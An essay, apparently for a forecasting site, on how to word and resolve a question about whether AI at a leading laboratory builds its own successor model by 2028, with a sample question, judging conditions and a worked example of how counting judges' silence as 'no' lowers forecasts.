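The evidence has to come from a model that AI actually built. The successor definition requires only that AI be able to build one, but an outsider can't verify an ability that a laboratory never uses, so forecasts on this question should be somewhat lower than forecasts for the definition. Judging the evidence also requires a standard for "take over". A direct removal test would require a group of researchers to work for months without AI, and no laboratory is likely to agree to that. A judge can instead compare the project with the laboratory's own history. For example, if people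 and AI together usually gain two points a month on a capability index, AI alone should gain at least one. The threshold of half is arbitrary, and it is stricter than Todd's test, which only compares AI alone with people alone.

Three evaluators with no financial interest in the company could decide the outcome by majority vote, since the company shouldn't judge its own work. The question should name them when it opens. They don't have to publish everything they see, and publishing a yes or no reveals fewer of the company's secrets than publishing a chart.

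The question needs one deadline for the event and a later one for the report, because METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic for a less demanding assessment. It also needs a rule for silence. A repaired version might read:

> Will at least two of the three judges report by June 30, 2029, that AI at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI built a successor by December 31, 2028? They may answer yes only if five conditions are met. First, AI did all the research and engineering on the new model's data, practice tasks, graders, design, training and testing, using nothing that people made for it after the project began. Work on chips, power, purchasing and security doesn't count. Second, people gave the AI only a written aim, a budget and access to computers. They could stop the project but not guide it. Third, the model has newly trained weights. On unseen tests, it is better at AI research than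 every model that worked on it, and no worse at any ability on a list that the judges published when the question opened. Fourth, it improved on the laboratory's previous best model at at least half the monthly rate of the previous generation, after adjusting for any difference in computing power. Fifth, the judges saw complete records, including those of failed attempts. If the judges don't report in time, the answer is no. A companion question asks whether they will report at all.

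The rule for resolving the question when the judges report nothing can change the forecast more than any of the numbered conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 40% chance of meeting the conditions by the end of 2028. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a laboratory will let the judges in and they will report that AI met the conditions. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that they will report that it didn't.

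Under the rule above, the forecaster should answer 20% (0.4 × 0.5), half their actual belief of 40%. The site could instead cancel the question when nobody reports. The probability of a yes would then be 0.20 and the probability of a no would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so a forecaster with the same belief should answer 0.20/0.32, or about 63%.

Counting silence as a no is the better rule because the question then always resolves and the site can score everyone. But readers also need the companion forecast, which here would be 32%. With both numbers, they can see that the 20% is low partly because the judges will probably never report.
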